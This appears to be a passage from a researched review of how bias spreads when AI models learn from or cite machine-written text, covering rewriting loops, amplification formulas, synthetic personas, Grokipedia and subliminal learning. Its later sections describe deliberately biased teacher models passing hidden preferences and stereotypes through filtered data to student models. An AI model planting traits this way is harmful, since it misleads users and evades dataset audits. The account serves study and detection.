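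Most of these experiments ran for ten rounds or fewer, which is too few to support a general theory of when such a loop keeps growing and when it levels off. Each model also trained on only one kind of text, much of which it had written itself. Developers of large models, by contrast, mix biographies and news with trillions of other tokens from many authors and models. Kovač and colleagues found that when they trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia articles together, the properties of one source had little effect on what happened to the other kinds of text. Invented biographies could therefore change how a model writes biographies if they made up a large part of the biographies in its training data, even if they were a very small part of the data as a whole.

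Finally, neither the biography experiment nor the GPT-2 experiment included the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot. That training could hide a skew learned from invented biographies or add a new one.

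## Job descriptions rewritten by a model: when bias levels off

Bias does not have to keep growing when a model works from its own output. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) had a small model write new job descriptions from its old ones for three rounds. By one measure, gender bias increased in text that started with little of it and decreased in text that started with more. They conclude that bias returns to a level particular to the model. The evidence for that level is thin, and the model was never trained on what it wrote. Bias can also level off when a model is trained on its own output, depending on how strongly the model exaggerates bias and how much human text remains in the training data.

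### Three rounds of rewriting

Developers often need more training examples than people have time to write. A common solution is to give a model a few handwritten instructions, ask it for similar ones, and use the results as prompts for more. Kattamuri and colleagues imitated this process with Gemma-2-2b-it, an open Google model with about two billion weights. They started with 50 instructions, such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse", and had the model write five new texts from each. They used those 250 texts as prompts for 1,250 more, and those as prompts for another 6,250.

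The starting instructions came from a list of 12 jobs associated with women, 12 associated with men and 20 neutral topics. The researchers varied the mix to make three starting sets with target bias levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A job description mentions no particular person unless the model adds one, so these texts are synthetic data but only partly fictional.

The researchers tracked the bias with two measures. The word-based measure is the share of gendered instructions that pair a job with the stereotypical pronoun, such as a nurse with "she". The other uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts. The researchers averaged the embeddings of the male-associated starting instructions and, separately, those of the female-associated ones. They counted a text as biased if its embedding was much closer to one average than to the other.

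| Starting set and measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bias, embeddings | 0.080 | 0.112 | 0.120 | 0.109 | +36% |
| Medium bias, embeddings | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.134 | −26% |
| High bias, embeddings | 0.273 | 0.241 | 0.226 | 0.203 | −26% |
| Low bias, words | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.267 | 0.342 | +71% |
| Medium bias, words | 0.467 | 0.560 | 0.557 | 0.579 | +24% |
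| High bias, words | 0.542 | 0.545 | 0.542 | 0.535 | −1% |

### Whether the bias had settled

Kattamuri and colleagues place the model's own bias level between 0.11 and 0.13 on the embedding measure. The medium-bias run fits this best because its bias fell quickly at first and then hardly changed. The high-bias run ended at 0.203, nearly twice the low-bias run's 0.109, and its bias fell more in the last round than in the one before. It may have been approaching the same level, but three rounds are too few to tell.

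The rise in the low-bias run depends on very few texts. A rate of 0.080 among 50 instructions means that four counted as biased. One more or fewer would have changed the rate by 0.02, and the whole increase over three rounds was 0.029. The paper's significance tests compare remedies with each other, not later rounds with earlier ones.

Some levelling off would be normal in this design because the model's weights never change. Suppose each rewrite makes 5% of the unbiased texts biased and 35% of the biased ones unbiased. At these invented rates, the biased share of any starting set moves towards 12.5%, where the two changes cancel out. After three rounds, a set that starts at 8% reaches 11.5%, and one that starts at 27.3% falls to 15.7%. The actual high-bias run was still above 20%, so it approached the supposed level more slowly than in this example, if at all.

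In a training loop, by contrast, the model learns from the texts, so the rates can change from round to round, which could also shift Gemma's level. The experiment therefore tests the effect of returning biased text to a model as a prompt, not as training data.

The embedding scores may also have fallen because the later texts drifted away from the original jobs, rather than because bias decreased. The two averages came from the starting instructions, so a text about time management, for instance, would be close to neither average and would score as unbiased.

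On the word-based measure, bias in the low-bias run rose from 0.200 to 0.342 and was still rising at the end. The other two runs finished at 0.535 and 0.579. The three runs could also be approaching a common level, but it would be around 0.55, well above where the low-bias run ended. If every gendered instruction concerned a stereotyped job, choosing pronouns at random would give 0.5, so 0.55 would be slightly more stereotyped than chance. The paper does not report how many instructions contained a pronoun, so it is hard to judge how reliable these figures are.

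### Adding gender-swapped copies

The researchers also tried to reduce the bias with *gender-swapped augmentation*, which pairs each gendered prompt with its opposite, such as a "male nurse" or a "female engineer". They compared it with a filter that removed strongly stereotyped instructions and a control that added neutral instructions until the set was just as large.

To score the results, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from a text's embedding whether the text was associated with men or women. The bias score is the absolute difference between the two predicted probabilities.

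| Remedy | Low starting bias | Medium | High | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.424 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.207 |
| Gender-swapped copies | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.018 |
| Filter | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.057 | 0.192 |
| Extra neutral instructions | 0.424 | 0.124 | 0.108 | 0.219 |

Kattamuri and colleagues report that gender-swapping reduced bias by an average of 91%. This figure is the fall in the mean score, from 0.207 to 0.018, and most of that fall comes from the low-bias set. The reductions in the three sets were 98.8%, 93.6% and 31.6%, which average 75%. Extra neutral instructions did not help, so the improvement came from the content of the swapped texts rather than their number. The filter nearly halved the score in one set and doubled it in another.

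On the embedding measure, the swapped texts looked more biased than the untreated ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. The two measures differ because the embedding measure counts strongly gendered texts whichever way they lean, while the classifier score seems to capture the balance between masculine and feminine texts. A text about a male nurse or a female engineer is clearly gendered, so it counts toward the embedding measure. Even a perfectly balanced set of very masculine and very feminine texts would score high on that measure.

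If so, gender-swapping succeeds partly because of how the test works. Swapping makes the numbers of male and female texts equal, and a classifier of this type trained on equal numbers will on average predict the two about equally often. The score is also a questionable guide to how much bias a model would learn, because without any remedy it is highest for the set that started with the least bias and lowest for the one that started with the most.

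The paper calls this a "downstream" result, a term that usually refers to how a model performs after training on the data, but the researchers did not train a language model on any of the texts. It is still unknown whether a model trained on swapped job descriptions would invent a more balanced set of nurses. It might even learn from phrases like "male nurse" that men in the job are exceptions. Changing only the pronoun would avoid this.

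### When a training loop grows and when it settles

A short formula shows how a training loop can either level off or keep growing. Let p(t) be the share of women among the engineers in the training text at round t, h their share in human-written text, and a the fraction of the training text that a model wrote. Then

p(t+1) = (1 − a)h + a·g(p(t)).

Here g(p) is the share of women among the engineers that a model invents after training on text where their share is p. Suppose that the model always multiplies the odds of a woman by the same number k, so that

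g(p) = kp / (1 − p + kp).

If k is 1, the model reproduces the share it learned. If k is below 1, it makes the shortage of women worse.

This example uses h = 30% and k = 0.8, which are illustrative values rather than measured ones. In the first round, the odds that an engineer is a woman fall from about 0.43 (30 to 70) to 0.34, so 25.5% of the engineers the model invents are women. The table shows the share of women in the training text after further rounds.

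| Round | All text machine-written (a = 1) | 90% machine-written (a = 0.9) | 35% machine-written (a = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 25.5% | 26.0% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 12.3% | 16.5% | 27.7% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 12.7% | 27.7% |
| Long run | 0% | 11.4% | 27.7% |

Without human text, every round multiplies the odds by 0.8 again, and the share of women falls towards zero. Any steady supply of human text stops the fall at the point where

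(1 − a)(h − p) = a(p − g(p)).

The left side is the correction from the human text, which grows as p moves away from h. The right side is the model's exaggeration. With 35% machine text, slightly more than the highest estimate for English pages in the web archive, the loop shifts the share by only 2.3 percentage points and settles within about three rounds. With 90%, it shifts the share by 18.6 points, and the share is still changing after ten rounds. In a short experiment, a loop that will settle could easily be mistaken for one that won't, because after one round the shares with 90% and 100% machine text are almost the same.

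A real model's k will depend on the subject and may change from round to round. In the animal stories set by a river, the odds that a gendered animal was female were about a quarter of the odds in stories written by people, which corresponds to a k of 0.26. OLMo 3's later training made invented workers more likely to be women, so k could be above 1 in a loop, and each round would then add women.

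The fixed limit on amplification that Taori and Hashimoto proved is a more general version of this result. Let δ be the largest gap that can arise between the skew of a model's output and the skew of its training data. If a fraction a of each round's new examples comes from the model, total amplification cannot exceed

δ / (1 − a).

A model that samples in exact proportion to its training data, as in the example of nurses and doctors, has a δ of zero. In the engineer example, δ is at most 4.5 points. With 35% machine text, the women's share in the model's output can therefore fall at most 6.9 points below the human share, and it settles 6.5 points below. With 90%, the limit is 45 points, which is uninformative because the share can't fall by more than 30.

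Their experiments, first published in 2022, included a stable loop and an unstable one. In the stable loop, a program labelled small pictures, half of which showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.3 points when it supplied half of the new labels, and by 0.8 points when it supplied four fifths. Meanwhile, its accuracy improved because the training set kept growing, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen steady progress.

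The unstable case involved photographs of activities, such as cooking, in which the people were mostly women. Human labellers had marked 70% of them as female, but the first model predicted 90%. After 16 rounds, the prediction was 95% when the model supplied half of the new labels and 97% when it supplied four fifths. With a constant k that turns 70% into 90%, the simple formula would give about 93% and 94%, so the real loop exaggerated slightly more. For activities dominated by men, the predictions became more male.

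A loop can also move away from human text in a way most people would welcome. When Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2 complete sentences with ordinary sampling, the share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5%. With beam search, it fell to 11.5%, even though 23% of the human-written examples were toxic.

### Why old human text slows the drift but may not stop it

In early experiments on model collapse, researchers often replaced each round's training data with the model's latest output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the earlier data and adding the new output. They trained small models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The "real" data was therefore already fiction generated by language models.

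When new stories replaced the old ones, the models became worse at predicting unseen stories from the original collection. A sample from the eighth round contains the phrase "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the models predicted unseen stories as well as before or better. The larger training set alone could not explain this, because models trained on an equally large set of only new stories still got worse, though more slowly.

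Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved for a simple type of statistical model that the error stays within a fixed limit if all the data remain. Each new batch makes up a smaller part of the pool, so by round i, a random mistake in it shifts the pool by only about 1/i of its original size. Random mistakes in different rounds point in different directions, and their squares add up as

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

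which never exceeds about 1.64.

The researchers did not measure social bias, and their proof does not settle whether it levels off. A model that systematically under-represents women errs in the same direction every time. Those shifts add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which has no upper limit. Suppose the pool of engineers starts with one batch of human text, gains an equally large machine-written batch each round, and never loses anything. With k = 0.8, the share of women falls from 30% to 23.9% after five rounds and to about 15% after 100, and it continues to fall. An archive of old human text slows the drift considerably, but a lasting balance also requires new human text.

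Similarly, in Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf's *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), fresh data slowed the loss of diversity in a model's output but did not stop it.

A later test of political slant fits the same pattern. When Wang, Cai and colleagues kept all the earlier news articles in the training data, the slant grew more slowly but did not fall below its original level. The slant did fall below that level in the GPT-2 experiment, but the human-written articles in that experiment were politically balanced, unlike those in the later test.

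In one case in the same paper, the slant of a retrained model does seem to level off. When the researchers restarted from the original Llama model in each round, its right-leaning share rose from 55.9% to 62.2%, then to 64.8% and 64.9%. The control with human articles reached 60.9%, so machine-written text accounted for only about four points of the final slant. When the researchers kept training the same model instead, machine-written text accounted for about twelve points.

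In that second version, the slant was still rising after three rounds, but each increase was about two thirds the size of the previous one. If this pattern continued, the right-leaning share would settle near 78%, but three rounds are too few to establish that it would.

*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) notes that nobody had established realistic general conditions under which repeated training on mixed data returns to the original distribution. It also warns that biases introduced early may persist or grow.

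### Correcting the mix on purpose

Developers can also change the training mix directly. In the engineer example, they could count every machine-written text about a woman 1.25 times. Because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, this would exactly cancel the model's exaggeration. The weighting only works while the data still contains some texts about women.

Wyllie and colleagues simulated both the loss and the correction in 2024 with chains of image generators and classifiers. In the celebrity photographs, the groups were men and women and the minority disappeared, so a group does not have to be tiny to vanish. The outcome varied widely between datasets. In a set of coloured digits, both colour groups survived. In another set of faces, the pictures deteriorated badly, but the balance of race and gender stayed roughly the same.

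The correction gives each combination of group and label an equal quota in every batch of training data, but it can draw only from a pool that is usually 25% larger than the batch. For a batch of 100 images and four combinations, each quota is 25 and the pool contains 125 images. If one combination makes up 8% of the pool, only ten of its images are available. The program fills the other 15 places at random from the remaining images, most of which belong to the majority.

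Resampling during the training of the image generators preserved the balance of groups better than no intervention, but it did not achieve equal representation in the celebrity photographs. In the other set of faces, the first generator produced too few people of some races for the quotas to work. Wyllie and colleagues also warn that repeated selection can expose a small group's images to more rounds of copying, which may speed up their decline. They chose equal quotas for the simulation and state that they do not claim this mix is right for every task.

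Using human data for half of the training set slowed the drift in the experiments, much as it does in the formula. But the researchers assumed, as in the later news test, that badly served users leave, so the human half also gradually came from fewer of those users.

A developer might not notice any of this. When Wyllie and colleagues tested each classifier against the labels from the one before it, some chains appeared to have nearly 100% accuracy and almost no unfairness. They saw the decline when they compared the classifiers with the original data. An audit of a training loop therefore needs a baseline from before the loop began, such as an archive of human text or official statistics.

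### Mixed results from image models

Other image experiments do not show a consistent increase in bias. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, replaced between 20% and 100% of the photographs in two collections with pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They then trained programs to match pictures with text or to write captions. As the share of generated pictures rose, the gap between age groups in one matching test widened, the gap between men and women narrowed, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. Half of the results for the matching program had no clear trend.

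The researchers suggest two reasons. First, the original photographs were already heavily skewed toward lighter skin. A sample from one collection had 3,166 images of people with lighter skin and 318 of people with darker skin. If the generated pictures had a similar skew, replacing the originals would change little, as when k is close to 1. Second, Stable Diffusion often blurred faces, which may have kept the programs from learning about gender or age. An image generator that produced clearer faces would remove that protection. The experiment also covered only one replacement, so it could not show whether small changes would build up over several rounds.

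Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, ran up to ten rounds with images of coloured digits and everyday things. They measured bias across categories such as colour, not social groups. The same data made some classifiers fairer and others less fair. They propose that bias is multiplied by a factor in each round, growing if the factor is above 1 and shrinking if it is below. The factor depends on the dataset, the model and the quality of the generated images, but they did not estimate it separately. If the factor stayed constant, bias could only grow or fade away. For bias to level off in between, the factor must change or there must be a correction, such as the human text in the formula above.

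*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports a steady shift toward male patients in a model trained repeatedly on its own medical images. The share of men rose from 53% in the real images to 70% by the fourth round, while the share of women fell from 47% to 31%. If the change was even across rounds, the odds of a patient being female shrank to about 0.84 of their previous value in each round, close to the k of 0.8 in the engineer example. The patients' ages also narrowed to around 60.

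The biographies that Proskurina and colleagues generated without a human-written opening could provide a comparable figure for fictional text, because the model could choose each nurse's sex itself. Counting the female nurses in each of the five rounds would show whether their share kept rising or levelled off.

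## Synthetic datasets passed from one model to another

Many developers use a strong model to write stories, exercises or descriptions of people, and then train another model on the results, rather than waiting for a crawler to collect machine-written text. The text is certain to enter the second model's training data because the developer puts it there deliberately. It is less certain whether the text is skewed, and whether it makes the second model more biased than other data would have.

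### Millions of invented people

The chip maker NVIDIA publishes a large collection of personas, which are profiles of fictional people, and uses it to train its Nemotron language models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* (2025) introduced the first set in June 2025. In October, *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) introduced a set of 6 million American personas with more than 560 occupations. The collection has since grown to about 53 million personas from seven countries, according to NVIDIA's undated guide *Designing Nemotron-Personas*.

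A program first draws five personality scores for each persona, then a record of age, sex, education, occupation, marital status and place. The record comes from a statistical model fitted to census tables and similar sources, so these attributes occur together about as often as they do in the real population. If each attribute were drawn independently, a three-year-old could be recorded as a married surgeon. A language model then invents the person's cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies. Finally, it writes nine descriptions of the person, on topics such as how they spend money and how they behave as a patient.

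This method should prevent the skew in the hypothetical nurse biographies, because the share of women comes from official statistics rather than the language model. But the census has no figures for ambitions or hobbies, so the model invents these, given the person's sex and occupation. It could have the male nurses plan to run a department and the female nurses plan to spend more time with their families, and the share of women would still be correct. NVIDIA tells the model to avoid stereotypes, but also to suggest cultural heritage through practices and traditions and never mention it directly, which could invite stereotypes.

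NVIDIA uses the personas in several stages of Nemotron's training. It joins their profiles together to make long training texts, and uses them to play the users in simulated conversations, vary logic puzzles and write requests that a model should refuse. This is evidence that invented people become training data for released models, and it is more direct than the evidence from the web surveys, but it does not show any effect on bias.

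### A dataset without a bias check

Other synthetic datasets have no census to match. *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2026) presents CommonSyn, a set of 83,184 sentences that each combine three to five everyday words in a plausible scene. For "bicycle", "ride" and "street", a suitable sentence might describe a woman cycling down the street instead of walking. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B wrote the sentences, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated their plausibility from 1 to 10. The researchers then selected sentences that were rated highly and had little similarity to the others.

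The results show why such data appeals to developers. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on CommonSyn, an automated judge rated 47% of its sentences at least as good as human ones, compared with 32% after training on a human-written set and 19% with no extra training. The human-written set also made Llama much worse at finishing short stories, while CommonSyn did not.

Zhang and colleagues left an evaluation of social bias to later work and advise others to carry one out before using the data in a product. Their check for variety can't replace that evaluation, because a set in which every nurse is a woman could still score well if the nurses appear in different situations. The plausibility rating could add bias if Gemini rates male nurses as slightly less plausible.

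Invented personas can also affect a model's writing in unintended ways. For comparison, the team trained Llama on sentences that a model had written with various personas in mind. Llama picked up a role-playing style and worked characters' backgrounds into its sentences, making the sentences less plausible.

### Personas whose opinions drift

Personas built from census data may still not have representative opinions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, used six open models to create about a million personas from census records of age, sex, race and state. The first version used only the census record. In the second, a model chose details such as education and occupation from fixed lists. In the third, it also invented political views and leisure interests, and in the fourth it wrote a free-form description. The researchers then had models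 vote and answer survey questions as these personas.

The more detail the models invented for the personas, the further the simulated votes shifted to the left of the real results. With Llama 3.1 70B, the personas based only on census records came closest to the actual 2024 presidential vote, while those with free-form descriptions gave every state to the Democrats. As the amount of invented detail increased, the personas also more often preferred an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Their descriptions were full of words like "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioned hardship.

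The same model voted in each version, so the drift must come from the added text or from how the model interpreted it. The drift also appeared when one model voted as personas that another had written. The model Yi-34B was an exception and leaned strongly to the right.

Li and colleagues used the personas in simulated surveys and did not train a model on them. Their results are still relevant to NVIDIA's method, which also ends with free-form descriptions. NVIDIA fixes more details in advance, including occupation and personality, which may limit the drift.

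### Bias inheritance

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the training step in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. They define *bias inheritance* as the spread and amplification of bias when developers fine-tune a model on potentially biased synthetic data. They had Llama 3.1 8B write such data, mixed it with human data and fine-tuned Llama on the mixture. They kept the total amount of data constant and set the synthetic share at 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50%.

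To study gender, they used 3,600 biographies from six professions. The human-written ones came from the same collection as in Proskurina's experiment. To study culture, they used 2,833 answers to opinion questions from Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish perspectives. They asked Llama for six kinds of deliberately biased text, and for neutral biographies for which they gave no instructions about gender. The main results from the ten tasks follow.

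| Task | Effect of the synthetic text |
|---|---|
| Recognising a profession from a biography | More accurate for men, less accurate for women |
| Recommending a salary | Higher for both sexes, but with a larger rise for men |
| Recommending whom to hire | More Spanish and fewer Arabic candidates |
| Detecting prejudice against a group, such as misogyny | Less accurate, especially at high synthetic shares |
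| Less closely related tasks, such as detecting hate speech | Generally more accurate at shares of 10% and 20% |
| Writing stories | More negative adjectives for Arabic culture at shares of 20% and 50%, fewer for Spanish culture |

The neutral biographies are the closest to what a developer would normally produce. Most of the architects in them were men, but women outnumbered men in the other five professions, including professors and software engineers. Yet when the researchers trained Llama for several rounds on equal parts of neutral and human biographies, the salaries it recommended rose for men and fell for women. A model can therefore treat women worse after training on a dataset that contains plenty of them, and an audit that only counted characters would miss this.

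The direction of the effect depends on the model. In a larger test with GPT-4o mini, Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 human biographies with biased synthetic ones. Recommended salaries rose for women and fell for men, and the model recommended more women for hiring. The researchers suspect that the model's earlier fairness training caused this response to the biased text, but they did not test this.

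They also tried three remedies, none of which worked everywhere:

- Adding a warning that a text may be biased worked best for simple biases and for classification. It helped more with gender than with culture.
- Replacing words that identify a group with a blank worked best when only 5% of the data was synthetic. At higher shares, subtler signs of bias remained.
- Penalising differences between the average embeddings of the synthetic and human texts helped with classification and salaries, mostly at shares of 5% and 10%. It was less useful for hiring.

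The experiment is only indirect evidence about datasets passed between models, because Llama learned mostly from its own output. Much of that text was also deliberately biased, so ordinary synthetic data may have weaker effects in the same proportions.

### When a model learns from unrelated text

Deleting every biased passage may not be enough either, because a model can pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated data, an effect called *subliminal learning*. Alex Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model, GPT-4.1, to love owls, had it write number sequences, and trained a student model on them. Students trained this way mentioned their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026).

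A simplified calculation shows how this can happen when teacher and student start with the same weights. Suppose that further training makes the teacher love owls by changing its weights by a small amount d. Let J be a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. When the two models write numbers, their outputs then differ by about Jd. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's original change is

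dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²,

which is never negative. Learning to copy the numbers therefore tends to pull the student's weights in the direction that made the teacher love owls. If the models start with different weights, the difference between them is no longer small and the argument does not apply.

Transfer between different models happens, but it is usually much weaker. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) trained many small student models on numbers generated by teacher models that favored a particular animal. It counted the runs in which a student gave that animal a higher probability than any student in a control group. The last column shows the median rise in probability among those runs only.

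| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

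These results contradict the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that teacher and student must share their starting weights. A few pairs with different starting weights showed rises of up to 61 points. But in *Beyond Owls* (2026), a learned skill did not pass to a different model. A teacher that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated questions, and a student from another model family was then trained on those answers. The student scored 9.5% on letter counting, compared with 9.3% in the control.

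The transfer of a preference between models depends on the training method as well as the data. Restricting how the student's weights can change can strengthen the transfer, even though it might seem the safer choice. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained copies of Qwen2.5 7B on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When they allowed all the weights to change, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they used the most restricted form of LoRA, a common method that saves computing resources by limiting how the weights can change, it did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, the preference passed on strongly under both methods.

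Ordinary prose can also carry a preference. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a model with a preference for tigers paraphrased a set of everyday instructions and answers, and a student model trained on the result came to prefer tigers too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that prose on a wide range of subjects can even pass a preference to a different model. Some of these cases may not be subliminal, since Feng and colleagues cite later work in which people and models could often find subtle traces of the preference by reading one such dataset.

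### Stereotypes in harmless-looking stories

Social stereotypes can pass between models in a similar way. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) deliberately made teacher models biased and had them produce creative writing, computer code and solutions to maths problems. They filtered out any text that referred to the targeted group, even indirectly. They then trained student models with seven or eight billion parameters on the remaining data, which included at most 3,700 pieces of creative writing per dataset.

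The researchers tested the students on the BBQ questions whose correct answer is always "unknown". If b is the model's tendency to choose stereotyped answers and c is its share of correct answers, the bias score is

100 × b × (1 − c).

Training on creative writing raised the average score for four stereotypes by 25.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 19.5 for Mistral 7B and 16.4 for OLMo 2 7B. Training on code raised it by 7.9 points on average, and the largest rise from maths was 2.5. The largest single increase was 46.3 points, in Llama's score for a stereotype of Muslims as dangerous. The figures for creative writing and code are the highest values reached during training, so they overstate the typical effect. For example, the increase for the stereotype of Muslims was 31.7 points after three passes through the data.

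The score also rises when a model guesses more often. With b fixed at 0.5, if correct answers fell from 90% to 50%, the score would rise from 5 to 25. But more guessing cannot fully explain the results, because Llama's average score for other religions fell by 3 points while its score for Muslims rose. The stereotypes also appeared when the students wrote freely. The share of answers that an automated judge labeled as biased against poor people rose from about 19% to 80%.

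The controls are more relevant to everyday synthetic data because an unaltered teacher wrote their creative texts. Llama's average score fell by 3.4 points in one control and rose by 0.9 in another, compared with a rise of 21.6 with the biased teacher. Ordinary machine-written stories therefore did not make the student noticeably more biased on this test. However, the filters had removed references to the targeted groups, so stories with openly stereotyped characters could still increase bias.

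As with the number sequences, the transfer was stronger when the teacher and student came from the same model family. Mistral's score rose by 19.3 points with a teacher from its own family and by 6.6 with a Llama teacher. OLMo's rose by 13.5 points with data from its own family and fell by 2.7 with Llama's. Using a dataset from an unrelated model is therefore less risky, but the risk is not always negligible.

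Cho and colleagues argue that the training adds a new bias instead of bringing out an existing one, partly because the effect is much larger for the targeted group than for others. But when they tried to pass on the opposite message, such as that poor people are diligent, the share of answers the judge flagged rose by less than 5 percentage points, compared with 26 to 62 for the stereotypes. This suggests the method works mainly by strengthening associations the student already has.

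The paper also reports that the student models' general abilities barely changed, with differences of −0.12 to +0.05 percentage points on science, maths and coding tests. These differences are suspiciously small, since one question in a thousand-question test is worth 0.1 points. They could be averages over several students. If they are fractions rather than percentages, some students lost up to 12 points, and a routine ability test could have revealed a problem.

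The researchers tested only supervised fine-tuning, a few stereotypes and models of up to 32 billion parameters, and they do not fully explain how the bias passes from one model to another. It is also unknown whether the effect would persist after the preference training that usually follows.

### Checking a dataset before training

Cho and colleagues propose a statistical check that can detect some hidden bias. It uses a model to measure whether the texts in a dataset become more likely after the model reads a suspected stereotype. The check compares this change with the effect of 20 unrelated control sentences and flags the dataset if the difference is unusually large.

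The check flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of the 12 neutral ones. With so few neutral datasets, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 22%. The check flagged all six datasets with the religious stereotype, but only one of the six with a stereotype about men as leaders. It also requires the auditor to know which stereotype to look for and to have a suitable model, ideally the one that wrote the data, since a model from another family produced false alarms.

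Testing the teacher for bias is useful but not sufficient. Tang and colleagues found that two teachers with about equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers had acquired them. The training method also matters, so a dataset that was harmless in one project may cause harm in the next. Feng and colleagues recommend that audits take into account how developers will use the data. A developer could train a small trial model with the planned settings and compare it with one trained on other data.

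All of these checks are easier if the dataset comes with a record of how it was made, including which model wrote it, what instructions that model received and which texts the makers removed. CommonSyn's makers name both the model that wrote the sentences and the one that rated them. A developer who plans to train a Qwen model on CommonSyn can therefore see that the teacher is also a Qwen model, and could compare the result with that of a student from another model family.

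## An AI-written encyclopedia cited by other chatbots

In the retrieval loop, a chatbot finds another model's published text through search and repeats it. This has happened on the open web with Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) launched on 27 October 2025. xAI's chatbot, Grok, writes the entries, and within three months ChatGPT and several other AI tools were citing them.

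Musk presented Grokipedia as a way to correct bias. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that he had called Wikipedia woke and an extension of "mainstream media propaganda". Grokipedia opened with 885,279 articles, compared with more than 7 million in the English Wikipedia.

Most entries concern real people and events, so they are synthetic data but fictional only where Grok made something up. For example, one entry merges two men named Bill Adair, the founder of the fact-checking site PolitiFact and a baseball coach, into one person. The PolitiFact founder describes the error in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026).

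### How Grok writes and corrects entries

According to PolitiFact, Musk said in a podcast that his team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles and "add, modify and delete". *What did Elon change?* (2025), a full comparison of Grokipedia and Wikipedia, found that the Grokipedia entries carrying Wikipedia's licence were on average 90% similar to the originals.

PolitiFact found that new passages lacked references, cited sources that did not support them, or made misleading or opinionated claims. A line added to the entry on the singer Feist says that her father died in May 2021 but cites an article from 2017.

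Readers can't edit entries directly, but they can submit suggestions through a form, which Grok approves or rejects. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reports that the median decision took about three minutes in the first months. Grok also submits its own suggestions, and by February 2026 it was making most of them, according to *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (CJR, 2026). Because Grok wrote the text, proposed most of the corrections and ruled on all of them, a bias in the model could survive every stage.

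Wikipedia has biases too, but its editors argue about them in public. Grokipedia's log of suggestions is a much poorer record. DiResta and Robertson found that after a mass rewrite on 14 March 2026, the log showed many previously accepted suggestions as rejected, even where the entry still contained the change.

### Sources and slant

The two encyclopedias share 57 of their 100 most cited domains. Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources per article, but *What did Elon change?* found that a lower share of them were reliable and a higher share were unreliable. Indicator counted 2.6 million Grokipedia citations to domains that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable or worse, which was 6.0% of the total and twice the share on English Wikipedia.

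Indicator also drew attention to 42 citations of the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront. Its other figures imply about 43 million citations in total, so roughly one in a million is to Stormfront. The 6.0% figure is a better measure of the encyclopedia as a whole. Wikipedia's own editors supplied the ratings, which someone who shares Musk's view of Wikipedia could object to. *What did Elon change?* also used a separate set of reliability scores, which weakens that objection.

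Grokipedia and Wikipedia differ less in political slant than the publicity suggests. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which both encyclopedias mostly framed topics in a left-leaning way, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. It also notes that the two diverge most on political and controversial subjects, where Grokipedia uses unreliable sources even more. An average over all entries, most of which have nothing to do with politics, therefore understates the difference on those subjects.

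None of these figures measures social bias directly. An encyclopedia could be more right-wing than Wikipedia on taxation but describe women or migrants the same way Wikipedia does. Wikipedia is also not a neutral baseline, since its biases partly reflect who writes it and the sources they cite.

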